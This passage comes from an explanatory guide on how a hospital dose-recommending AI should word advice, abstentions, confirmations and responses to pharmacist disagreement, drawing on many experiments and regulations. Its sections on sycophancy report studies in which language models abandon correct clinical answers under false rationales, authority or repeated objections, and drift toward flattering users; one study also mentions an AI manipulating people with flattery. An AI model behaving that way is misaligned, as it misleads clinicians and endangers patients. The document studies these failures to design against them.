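Asking questions has a side effect, though. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or finding an apartment. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, then gave a plan that followed their choices. Each person saw three plans, two of which each broke a stated requirement.

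| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted sound plans unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted plans with a mistake unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions accepted more sound plans and more faulty ones, and the difference between the two acceptance rates stayed about the same. Accepting more of the sound plans was partly reasonable, because those plans fitted their preferences better. People who answered questions also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant did not change significantly.

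People were especially likely to miss mistakes in the parts of the plan that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of the plans with a mistake there, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. In one scenario, a person needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves and followed their preference, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks. After deciding who would install it, people may have felt that the whole installation was taken care of. Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether the effect came from the questions themselves or from the personalized plans.

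Zheng and colleagues' questions were about preferences, and the request already contained every requirement. A question about a kidney test can prevent an error, so the hospital should still ask it, but should expect pharmacists to look less closely at the dose the AI then recommends. Zheng and colleagues suggest running extra automatic checks on the parts of the AI's answer that a question has covered, and asking users afterward to compare the result with their requirements. The next message could therefore repeat the value the pharmacist entered and ask them to compare it with the laboratory report.

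### Withholding the recommendation

Sometimes nobody can supply the missing fact, or the case is too different from any the hospital has tested. The tool can then abstain, which means it withholds a recommendation and displays a notice that it has done so. Abstaining prevents people from accepting a bad recommendation on that case, but it may change how they treat later advice.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on this, which analyzed the results of 455 people. Participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had two good options, and the others were clearly worse. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they were right.

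For one group, the AI advised on every decision. For the other, it withheld advice on two of the middle four decisions and showed only "No advice available." The last two decisions were the test, because there the AI advised everyone and always recommended a good option that the participant had not picked. These are the shares who switched to it:

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
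|---|---|---|
| Self-perceived experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between self-rated experts and other participants. The drop among the non-experts could be due to chance. The experts were roughly the top 30% by self-rated financial skill, and many may have had no professional training. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention, so a newly qualified pharmacist who feels confident might react as these experts did.

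Among self-perceived experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance of advice. When their first answers were wrong, these experts accepted advice at similar rates in both groups before the first abstention (61% with abstention and 57% without). Afterward, the rates were 67% with abstention and 41% without. This analysis was exploratory and used few observations.

The researchers think constant advice tires people who already have a firm view. Experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale). However, in the statistical analysis, this reduction in effort accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the rise in acceptance, so most of the rise remains unexplained.

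The design limits what a hospital can conclude from these results. The software chose at random when to abstain, so the experiment does not show what happens when a tool withholds advice on hard cases. The advice was always sound, so accepting more of it could only help or make no difference. With a tool that is sometimes wrong, the same rise in acceptance could increase over-reliance. Wolczynski and colleagues also told participants beforehand that the AI would advise when its input would be beneficial. A blank space without this explanation might have had a different effect.

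A hospital should therefore have the assistant withhold a dose because the dose would be unreliable, and treat any effect on later acceptance as uncertain. It should also tell pharmacists the rule, for example: "The assistant gives no dose when a required test is missing or out of date." This example wording is untested, and it must match what the software does. The order must show that the assistant has withheld a dose, because pharmacists may take silence as approval. Suggesting a next step seems particularly important for less confident pharmacists, who might otherwise feel left without help.

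### A message for an order with no recent kidney test

Suppose an order arrives for a drug whose dose depends on kidney function, and the latest kidney test in the chart is 11 months old. Nobody has tested the wording of either message below. The first is a vague hedge:

> "I'm not sure, but it seems like 500 mg every 12 hours may be appropriate. Kidney function can affect dosing."

The second names the missing fact:

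> "The system has not suggested a dose yet because this drug's dose depends on kidney function, and the latest kidney test in the chart is 11 months old. Look for a newer result, including any from another hospital, and enter it with its date. If you cannot find one, hold the order and call the prescriber about a new test. If the patient cannot wait, agree on a dose with the prescriber now."

The first message could make a pharmacist more cautious, as first-person hedges did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But it also gives a dose, which the pharmacist may accept for lack of anything better, as people accepted wrong advice in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. The sentence about kidney function is true of every order for this drug, so the pharmacist can't tell from it that this patient's test is out of date. A pharmacist could read it, remember that the patient's kidneys were fine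 last year and release the dose.

The second message gives the pharmacist no figure to accept and identifies a problem they can fix. It appears only when the test is older than the limit, so it carries information about this particular order. Its main drawback is delay. If most patients turn out to have normal kidney function, the hospital will have delayed many correct orders, and it should count those delays as well as the errors the message prevents.

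Once the pharmacist enters a result that shows reduced kidney function, the software can calculate a dose:

> "The suggested dose is 250 mg every 12 hours, based on the kidney test you entered, dated today. Compare the value you entered with the laboratory report. The assistant is wrong about one time in seven on orders for adults with reduced kidney function. Confirm the dose with the prescriber."

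The comparison would catch a typing mistake, and it prompts the pharmacist to look again at the part of the order they are most likely to consider settled. The order now falls in the evidence band for adults with reduced kidney function, so the message uses that band's claim and request.

The pharmacists, not the writer, should decide how old a kidney test can be before the message appears. A one-week limit might hold up half the hospital's orders and lead people to dismiss the message, while a one-year limit would have let this order through. The right limit probably depends on the patient, since kidney function can change within days in someone who is seriously ill.

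## Wording high-impact recommendations

A missing kidney test makes a recommended dose uncertain. Other doses need a special message even when the evidence for them is good, because a mistake would do so much harm. Writers sometimes use one label for both, such as "high risk", but a pharmacist could take that to mean that the dose is doubtful, the drug is dangerous or the patient is frail.

The harm values used earlier were 50 units for a wrong blood-thinner dose and 5 for a wrong antacid dose. If the pharmacist releases a blood thinner unchecked on a standard adult order, the expected harm is 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 units. For a kidney patient's antacid, it is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 units. The expected harm is twice as high for the blood thinner, even though its dose is more likely to be right.

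Recommendations should therefore state evidence and impact in separate sentences. "High confidence" could be accurate for the blood thinner, but it doesn't cover the risk of bleeding. "This drug can cause fatal bleeding" is true of every order for the drug, so it doesn't help the pharmacist judge whether this dose is right.

### Five things to state

A high-impact message should cover the five points below. The list is a matter of judgment, and nobody has tested it or the wording of the examples.

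| What to state | Why | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The action | The pharmacist can see exactly what they are approving | "Release 60 mg by injection every 12 hours." |
| Who is affected | It may expose an order opened for the wrong patient | "For the patient in bed 14, weight 62 kg." |
| Whether anyone can undo it | It tells the pharmacist whether a later check would be too late | "Doctors can only partly reverse this drug after the injection." |
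| The fact to verify | It gives the pharmacist a way to find an error | "Ask the ward whether the patient has already had a blood thinner today." |
| Who may approve | Nobody assumes that someone else will check | "If so, only the prescriber can approve another dose." |

Recommending a specific action can do harm when the AI is biased. In the 2022 study *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and chose whether to send medical help or contact the police for each one. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Advice from a biased AI swayed people's decisions when it told them what to do, but not when it only flagged a risk.

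A flag with so little influence might also fail to help when it is right. A dose message has to name a dose, but for a decision such as whether to stop a treatment, the writer could describe the danger and let the prescriber decide what to do.

### Making operators think before they accept

Some designers go beyond wording and add a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes operators think before they can proceed. It might require them to wait, to complete a check, or to make their own decision before they see the advice. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose.

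*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test with AI advice. The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI was right about three-quarters of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, participants had to either decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

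These are the results on the questions where the AI was wrong:

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the ingredient the AI named | 64% | 48% | – |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI's whole suggestion | 30% | 26% | – |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient to remove, but the small drop in over-reliance on its whole suggestion could be due to chance. People with no AI still did best on these questions. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a delay over asking for an initial decision.

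Buçinca and colleagues did not report under-reliance separately, but their overall scores allow a rough estimate. Across all questions, people removed the right ingredient 56% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately and 57% with cognitive forcing. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have done little good, or some harm, when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, though that difference may be noise.

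People rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on how much they would like to use the system, but not significantly. People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is another reason not to judge a design by its ratings alone.

Later results have been mixed. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tried giving people only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network; in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

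Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, measured both overreliance and underreliance on AI. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error. Before giving feedback, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both.

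People who examined assumptions over-relied less than people who considered changes, but none of these groups differed significantly from people who answered no questions, in either over-reliance or under-reliance. The group that examined assumptions had the highest accuracy in the raw results but the lowest after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks. The questions did not significantly change overall workload. People who answered both sets found them the most helpful but were not significantly more accurate.

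In *AI Watchdog* (2026), requiring people to reply to a warning brought no clear benefit. In the experiment, 150 people chatted with an AI that used manipulative techniques, such as flattery, to steer their choices. Without a warning, people followed 71.7% of its recommendations. A warning that appeared at the relevant moment and could be dismissed cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates.

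The plain warning had a large effect on some choices. Half the people who saw no warning chose a hotel that cost more and had a lower rating than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who saw the warning. The experiment did not test whether the warning also made people reject good advice.

Deciding first can also take longer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues described earlier, physicians who worked alone before seeing the AI's assessment took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who had it from the start. This difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. Almost all the physicians in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work.

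A hospital therefore has little reason to make pharmacists write a reflection or wait through a delay. A 30-second wait on each of forty orders would take 20 minutes, and pharmacists could spend that time thinking about something else. Asking them for one fact that could change the dose seems more promising, but none of these experiments tested this.

### Habituation and alert fatigue

Even a good confirmation can stop working once people have seen it hundreds of times, because people respond less to a message as it repeats. This is called habituation. Alert fatigue is the broader problem of people ignoring alerts because they get too many, most of them irrelevant. Changing a message's color or layout might slow habituation, but it can't make an irrelevant alert useful.

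*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two hospitals in Saudi Arabia, where about 5.1 million prescribed medications led to 4.4 million alerts. Inpatient orders produced 323 alerts per 100 medications. Staff overrode 95% of all alerts.

Many alerts may deserve to be dismissed. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers found that only 28 of 382 medication alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, so dismissing them all unread would usually have been right. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts clinicians often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts is probably higher for other drugs.

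Making alerts harder to dismiss is risky too. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reviews earlier work on soft stops, which ask for an extra click or a short justification, and hard stops, which prevent the user from continuing. Prompts for a justification have reduced inappropriate prescribing, but hard stops disrupt work and often lead to unsafe workarounds. *SimClinician* also reports that a confirmation step raised acceptance of AI diagnoses by 23%, but the clinicians in that test were simulated, so the result can't show how people would respond.

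### Why a high override rate doesn't prove that operators erred

Writers on medical AI often report that clinicians override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites a systematic review for this range, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020). The review found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies. Those studies examined alerts in ordering systems, with data from 2000 to 2017, so the range is weak evidence of how often pharmacists would override a modern AI tool.

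Poly and colleagues also looked at whether the overrides were appropriate, according to reviewers who compared them with patient records and guidelines. The share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Two of the studies, both of intensive care units, show why this matters:

| Study of dose alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
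| First | 93.0% | 88.8% | About 10 |
| Second | 96.8% | 43.9% | About 54 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The override rates are almost the same, but the calculation gives about five times as many inappropriate overrides for the second study.

Even the clinicians who override warnings most often may usually have good reasons. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight and colleagues examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction warnings, eight from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, and judged 68.2% appropriate. Some of the inappropriate overrides involved drug combinations that raise the risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

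An override judged "appropriate" may still have harmed the patient. Reviewers often accepted reasons such as "will monitor", and only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined harm to patients. An override rate also doesn't measure how often clinicians relied on alerts too much by accepting ones that were wrong.

### When an interruption is worth its cost

A hospital can decide where to interrupt pharmacists by comparing the harm an interruption prevents with the harm it causes. Let p be the chance that the dose is wrong, L the harm of missing the error, and d the share of otherwise missed errors that the interruption helps pharmacists catch. Let c be the cost of the interruption, including any needless calls it leads to. The interruption is worthwhile when:

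p × d × L > c, or p > c ÷ (d × L)

Suppose c is 0.5 units. The thresholds then depend heavily on how much attention pharmacists pay:

| Harm of a missed wrong dose | Interrupt above this chance of error if pharmacists catch half | If they catch one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 100% |
| 20 | 5% | 25% |
| 50 | 2% | 10% |

Interrupting pharmacists on a blood-thinner order with a 3% chance of error is worthwhile if they catch half the errors, but does more harm than good if habituation reduces that to one in ten. In that case, the hospital should keep the blood-thinner alert and first remove the alerts that pharmacists have learned to dismiss, since those may be why they no longer read this one.

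The hospital can also narrow the conditions that trigger an alert. Suppose it reviews 200 past blood-thinner orders and finds six wrong doses. Four were among the 40 patients who had arrived that day, some of whom had already received a blood thinner in an ambulance or at another hospital. The error rate is 10% for these patients and 1.25% for the other 160. If the threshold for interrupting is a 2% error rate, the software should interrupt only for patients who arrived that day. Pharmacists would then see 80% fewer interruptions, and the remaining ones would still cover four of the six errors. These figures are invented, and a real team would need more than 40 cases before relying on rates like these.

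For the other blood-thinner orders, the message can still show the impact and the fact to verify beside the dose, without requiring the pharmacist to respond. The hospital will need to measure d with real pharmacists, because small changes in d greatly change the result of this calculation.

### What EU and US rules require

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to make them clear enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's accuracy, known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. For the dose assistant, that could mean a separate performance figure for children's prescriptions.

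Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the supplier must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For some systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

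Neither article prescribes the wording of a message or requires an "Are you sure?" prompt. A standing disclaimer might make operators more aware of automation bias, but it would not help them interpret a particular recommendation, so by itself it is unlikely to satisfy either article.

These requirements do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. A dose assistant that EU law treats as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

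The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that some software that advises health professionals is exempt if it meets four legal criteria, and that the FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026. The guidance is not binding, but it shows how the agency interprets the law.

The fourth criterion, which matters most for wording, is that health professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. According to CITI Program, a training provider, the FDA expects them to see the data the software used, its performance in clinical validation and its known limitations. The output should also identify missing or unusual inputs and the patient details behind the recommendation. For example, a message that includes the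 date of the kidney test supports independent review better than one that gives only a dose.

Software for urgent decisions is harder to exempt from regulation as a medical device. According to the FDA, professionals might not be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation when a decision is time-critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not defined "time critical". A hospital can't assume that adding an explanation will exempt a tool if clinicians don't have time to question its recommendations.

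The guidance also affects whether to show one recommendation or several. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the FDA now intends not to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate" either, and software that predicts time-critical events remains a focus of its oversight. A developer whose dose assistant shows a single dose should therefore get legal advice before assuming that the tool is exempt.

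### Two confirmations for a blood thinner

Suppose a patient arrived by ambulance this morning, and the assistant recommends a blood thinner. Nobody has tested the wording of either confirmation below. The first is generic:

> "High-risk drug. Are you sure you want to continue?"
>
> Buttons: "Yes" and "No"

The second is specific:

A confirmation screen for a high-impact recommendation could read: "You are about to release 60 mg of a blood thinner, by injection every 12 hours, for the patient in bed 14 (62 kg). Too much can cause fatal bleeding, and doctors can only partly reverse the drug after the injection. In our tests, the assistant's dose was wrong on 4 of 40 blood-thinner orders for patients who had arrived that day. Ask the ward whether this patient has already had a blood thinner today, including in the ambulance. Enter the drug and time, or 'none'. If the patient has had one, only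 the prescriber can approve another dose." The screen would have two buttons, "Release 60 mg" and "Hold and call prescriber".

With the generic confirmation, the pharmacist has to say whether they are sure, and they may be sure of a wrong dose. The only information it gives is that the drug is dangerous, which they already know. If the same box appears on every order for a high-risk drug, they will probably learn to click "Yes" without reading it.

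The specific confirmation directs the pharmacist to a fact that the assistant can't see and that could make the dose wrong. It also describes the impact in the first paragraph and the evidence in the second, so neither affects how the other is worded. The buttons name what will happen, so a pharmacist who skips the text still sees the dose.

However, it takes longer to read, and the call to the ward could take several minutes, which is another reason to limit it to patients who arrived that day. Requiring an entry may also add nothing, as in the *AI Watchdog* experiment, although people there had to write a reply to a warning, which is a different task from looking up a fact.

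Pharmacists could also get into the habit of typing "none" without calling. The hospital can check a sample of these entries against ambulance and transfer records. If many are wrong, the hospital should stop relying on pharmacists to ask. The admitting nurse should record any earlier dose instead, so that the assistant can account for it before recommending another.

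## What to say when the operator disagrees

A pharmacist who changes the dose an AI assistant recommended may be correcting an error or introducing one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls rejecting wrong advice a corrective override and rejecting right advice a detrimental override. Nobody can tell at the time which kind an override is, so the message the assistant shows next has to suit both.

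The type of order gives some indication of who is right. In the hospital's invented test, the assistant and the pharmacists worked through the same 1,000 orders separately. If we assume that they never made a mistake on the same order, they would have disagreed on 220 of them:

| Type of order | Disagreements | Assistant right | Pharmacist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adult orders | 78 | 60 | 18 |
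| Adults with reduced kidney function | 87 | 42 | 45 |
| Children | 55 | 18 | 37 |
| All orders | 220 | 120 | 100 |

If the assistant always switched to the pharmacist's dose when they disagreed, 120 wrong doses would go through, compared with 100 if the pharmacist always switched to the assistant's. To let fewer than 100 through, they have to find out why their doses differ.

### The exchange step by step

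Suppose the assistant suggests 500 mg every 12 hours on a standard adult order, and the pharmacist enters 250 mg instead. The exchange could follow six steps, though nobody has tested the sequence or the wording.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge the choice | "You entered 250 mg. The suggested dose is 500 mg." |
| State the fact on which the doses differ | "500 mg assumes normal kidney function, based on the test of 3 March." |
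| Ask for information the tool lacks | "Do you have a newer result, or other information that is not in the chart?" |
| Update only on new evidence | The software recalculates if the pharmacist enters a new test result. |
| Say whether the advice changed, and why | "Changed to 250 mg because of today's kidney test." |
| Record the decision or escalate it | "Release 250 mg" or "Hold and call prescriber" |

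The acknowledgment should state what the pharmacist did without praising or criticizing it. "Good catch" would be false for 60 of the 78 disagreements on standard adult orders, and "Are you sure you want to ignore this recommendation?" would wrongly suggest that the other 18 were mistakes.

The software doesn't have the pharmacist's reason for preferring 250 mg, but it can look for a likely one by changing one input at a time and checking which change would make the assistant suggest 250 mg. If reduced kidney function would, the message should mention the kidney test. If no change would, the message can list the weight, test date and indication that the assistant used, and include the question "Which of these is wrong?"

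New evidence is a fact that could change the dose and someone else could check, such as a dated test result or another drug the patient is taking. A job title or a second "I disagree" doesn't count. An argument is harder to classify, because it can sound convincing even when it is wrong.

### When the tool gives in

Language models sometimes abandon a correct answer because a user objects to it. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 with 308 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases. The study varied who objected, what reason they gave and how often they repeated the objection.

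In one test, GPT-4o answered a question and then received a message saying that its answer was wrong and another was correct. Some messages came from a clinician with stated authority, some included a detailed rationale, and some had both. The rationales for right answers came with the questions. For wrong answers, the researchers had GPT-4o write plausible but false rationales in advance.

| What the message contained | Right answers changed to the wrong one | Wrong answers corrected |
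|---|---|---|
| Only a different answer | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Authority | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| A rationale | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Authority and a rationale | 38.7% | 97.8% |

A valid rationale corrected almost every error, so a tool that ignored clinicians' reasons would miss many corrections. But GPT-4o also accepted nearly a third of the false rationales.

As a rough illustration, if the assistant responded to rationales as GPT-4o did, and pharmacists gave one in all 220 disagreements, it would switch to the pharmacist's dose about 131 times. That dose would be wrong in about 37 of those cases, and the hospital would lose a useful check. In the other 89, the assistant would keep its dose and be right about 83 times. Real pharmacists' mistaken rationales may be more or less convincing than the invented ones, and GPT-4o is an old model, so the hospital would need to measure these rates for its own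 tool.

Who objected also mattered. These are the shares of cases in which each model switched to the clinician's answer when the two initially differed:

| How the prompt described the clinician | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 2.0% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Specialist in the field | 12.8% | 5.8% | 14.4% |
| Wrong on all nine previous cases | 0.8% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
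| Right on all nine previous cases | 18.8% | 9.0% | 16.6% |

A clinician's record is relevant if it is true, but the models saw only a sentence about the nine cases. An adviser's status could also make a model disregard good advice. When a medical student gave the right answer, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than with no advice.

When a single physician named a wrong answer, GPT-4o changed 1.4% of its correct answers. It changed 22.0% when three physicians did so and 24.1% when a hospital review committee did. GPT-4o changed no more than 1.3% when the message also included a statement that the current clinical guideline supported its original answer. GPT-4o didn't check the guideline, and this test used only questions it had answered correctly, so the same statement might stop a model from correcting a real mistake.

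Over ten rounds of plain disagreement with no new information, GPT-4o changed 22.7% of its correct answers at least once, though it usually changed back. When the message named a particular wrong answer, it changed fewer of them (16.0%), but those changes lasted longer.

Newer models also give in during longer conversations. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which a caregiver asked for advice about a child, an older parent or an animal. It looked at cases where a model had answered a neutral question appropriately. If the caregiver preferred a worse option, the share of conversations with inappropriate advice by the fifth turn was 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points higher, depending on the model, than in neutral conversations of the same length.

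Every model's rate of inappropriate advice rose most at the second turn. Claude Sonnet 5 had given such advice in 7.1% of cases after one turn, 42.0% after two and 70.2% after five. Practical objections were especially likely to lead to inappropriate advice. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by the fifth turn was 33.9% when the caregiver only preferred the worse option and 65.2% when they also focused on whether the better care was manageable. A pharmacist might similarly object that nobody on the ward is free to take a blood sample, which may be true but doesn't make the dose any safer.

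Language models played the caregivers and judged most of the answers, and none of the users was a pharmacist, so the rates may not apply in a hospital. The jump at the second turn is still a good reason to keep the exchange short.

The hospital can also prevent some of this by having the software calculate the dose only from structured entries, such as a test result with a date and source. Seniority, repetition and eloquence then can't change the dose. A typed argument can go to the prescriber or a senior pharmacist, who can judge whether it is right. The assistant will, however, miss some valid arguments that don't fit any field. Someone could also enter a false result, but a colleague can check it against the laboratory record.

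### When the tool keeps arguing

A tool that never changes its advice can also do harm by leading an operator to abandon a correct decision, and a single contradiction may be enough. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) asked 81 people to choose among three diagnoses for patients described in short texts. Participants then heard an AI recommendation and could change their choice. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance, and the software confirmed or contradicted each participant's choice on a random schedule.

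| | AI confirmed the choice | AI contradicted the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence (seven-point scale) | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to the final decision | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The schedule didn't depend on which diagnosis was right, so the advice swayed people regardless of its accuracy. The researchers never scored any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment can't show whether people's decisions got better or worse. Unsurprisingly, people seldom change an answer after someone agrees with it. The participants were mostly young laypeople, and a pharmacist with a chart to consult might be harder to sway.

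Agreement raised participants' confidence by almost one point, while disagreement barely lowered it on average. Participants who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction became a little less confident (−0.36), and those who switched were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one (+0.24). If the assistant drops a correct dose when the pharmacist objects, the pharmacist may therefore release the wrong one with more confidence than before.

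Further argument may also persuade operators who are unsure rather than those who are wrong. In an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements on visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found that each additional point of a person's confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right. So an unsure pharmacist with the correct dose might give way, while a confident one with the wrong dose might not. The data came from only 27 people.

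*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports earlier findings that talking with an AI can improve appropriate reliance compared with reading a fixed explanation, but can also lead to over-reliance when the AI is wrong. A reasonable limit for the dose assistant is to state the fact once and ask one question. If the pharmacist has nothing to add, a person should settle the disagreement.

### Sycophancy and decisions

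Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or favor what they already think. The evidence on how it affects decisions is mixed, though it seems an obvious danger when operators disagree with a tool.

In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among people who worked with a standard GPT model. The GPT group still became more confident. Batista and Griffiths argue that a sycophantic AI supplies examples that fit the user's current guess, so the user never sees examples that would show the guess is wrong.

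A much broader experiment had a more reassuring result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill or dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking with a chatbot for a few minutes. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning.

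The chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, although most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the gap to widen. On tasks with a right answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, a small gain. A version prompted to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, and people found it less useful.

The content of the chatbot's replies probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot tended to side with the user but still brought up facts and opposing arguments. The gap narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments, stated more facts or, on tasks with a right answer, mentioned a number close to that answer. These correlations don't prove that the facts caused the change. Conlon and Schwardmann also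 found no evidence that flattery made criticism easier to accept.

For the dose message, this is a reason to leave out compliments and keep the fact that counts against the pharmacist's choice. "You may well be right, and 250 mg is a sensible dose" omits the normal kidney test, the one fact that might alert the pharmacist to a mistake.

### Two exchanges in the pharmacy

Both exchanges begin with the same order. The pharmacist has changed the suggested 500 mg to 250 mg, and the screen shows this message. None of the wording has been tested.

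> "You entered 250 mg. The suggested dose is 500 mg, which assumes normal kidney function (test of 3 March). Do you have a newer result, or other information that is not in the chart?"

Suppose the pharmacist has just received a letter from another hospital with a kidney test from this morning. They enter the result, which shows reduced kidney function, and the software recalculates the dose:

> "The suggested dose has changed from 500 mg to 250 mg every 12 hours because you entered a kidney test dated today. Compare your entry with the letter. The assistant is wrong on about one in seven orders for adults with reduced kidney function. Confirm the dose with the prescriber."

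The message gives the reason for the change, so the pharmacist can see that the result changed the dose and their objection didn't.

Now suppose the pharmacist has no new result and types, "250 mg is right. I have been doing this for twenty years." The screen shows:

> "The suggested dose is still 500 mg, because the latest kidney test in the chart is normal. If something about this patient worries you, tell the prescriber. Agree on a dose with them before you release the order."

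The pharmacist types, "It should be 250 mg." The software adds no further argument:

> "Your dose: 250 mg. Suggested dose: 500 mg. Call the prescriber to settle the difference."

The pharmacist may still be right. Someone with twenty years of experience can notice that a patient looks frail before being able to say what is wrong, and the prescriber can ask about that.

### When and how to escalate

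An unresolved disagreement is a good reason to call the prescriber, whichever dose the pharmacist prefers. In the table of disagreements, for standard adult orders, the assistant's dose is wrong in 23% of cases and the pharmacist's in 77%. Both figures are far above the 4.8% threshold for a query. The hospital already queries orders for children and kidney patients, so calling about unresolved disagreements would add at most 78 calls per 1,000 orders.

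If pharmacists would otherwise have released the assistant's dose on those 78 orders, the calls would prevent 18 errors and so avoid 360 units of harm. The other 60 calls would be needless and cause 60 units of harm. The actual benefit would probably be smaller, because pharmacists see the assistant's dose immediately on standard adult orders and so would disagree with it less often than they did when working separately. The hospital should also set a minimum difference in dose that requires a call, so that nobody has to call about rounding.

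The message to the prescriber should set out both doses and the fact on which they differ:

> "The pharmacist recommends 250 mg because the patient seems frail. The assistant recommends 500 mg because the kidney test of 3 March was normal. Which dose do you want?"

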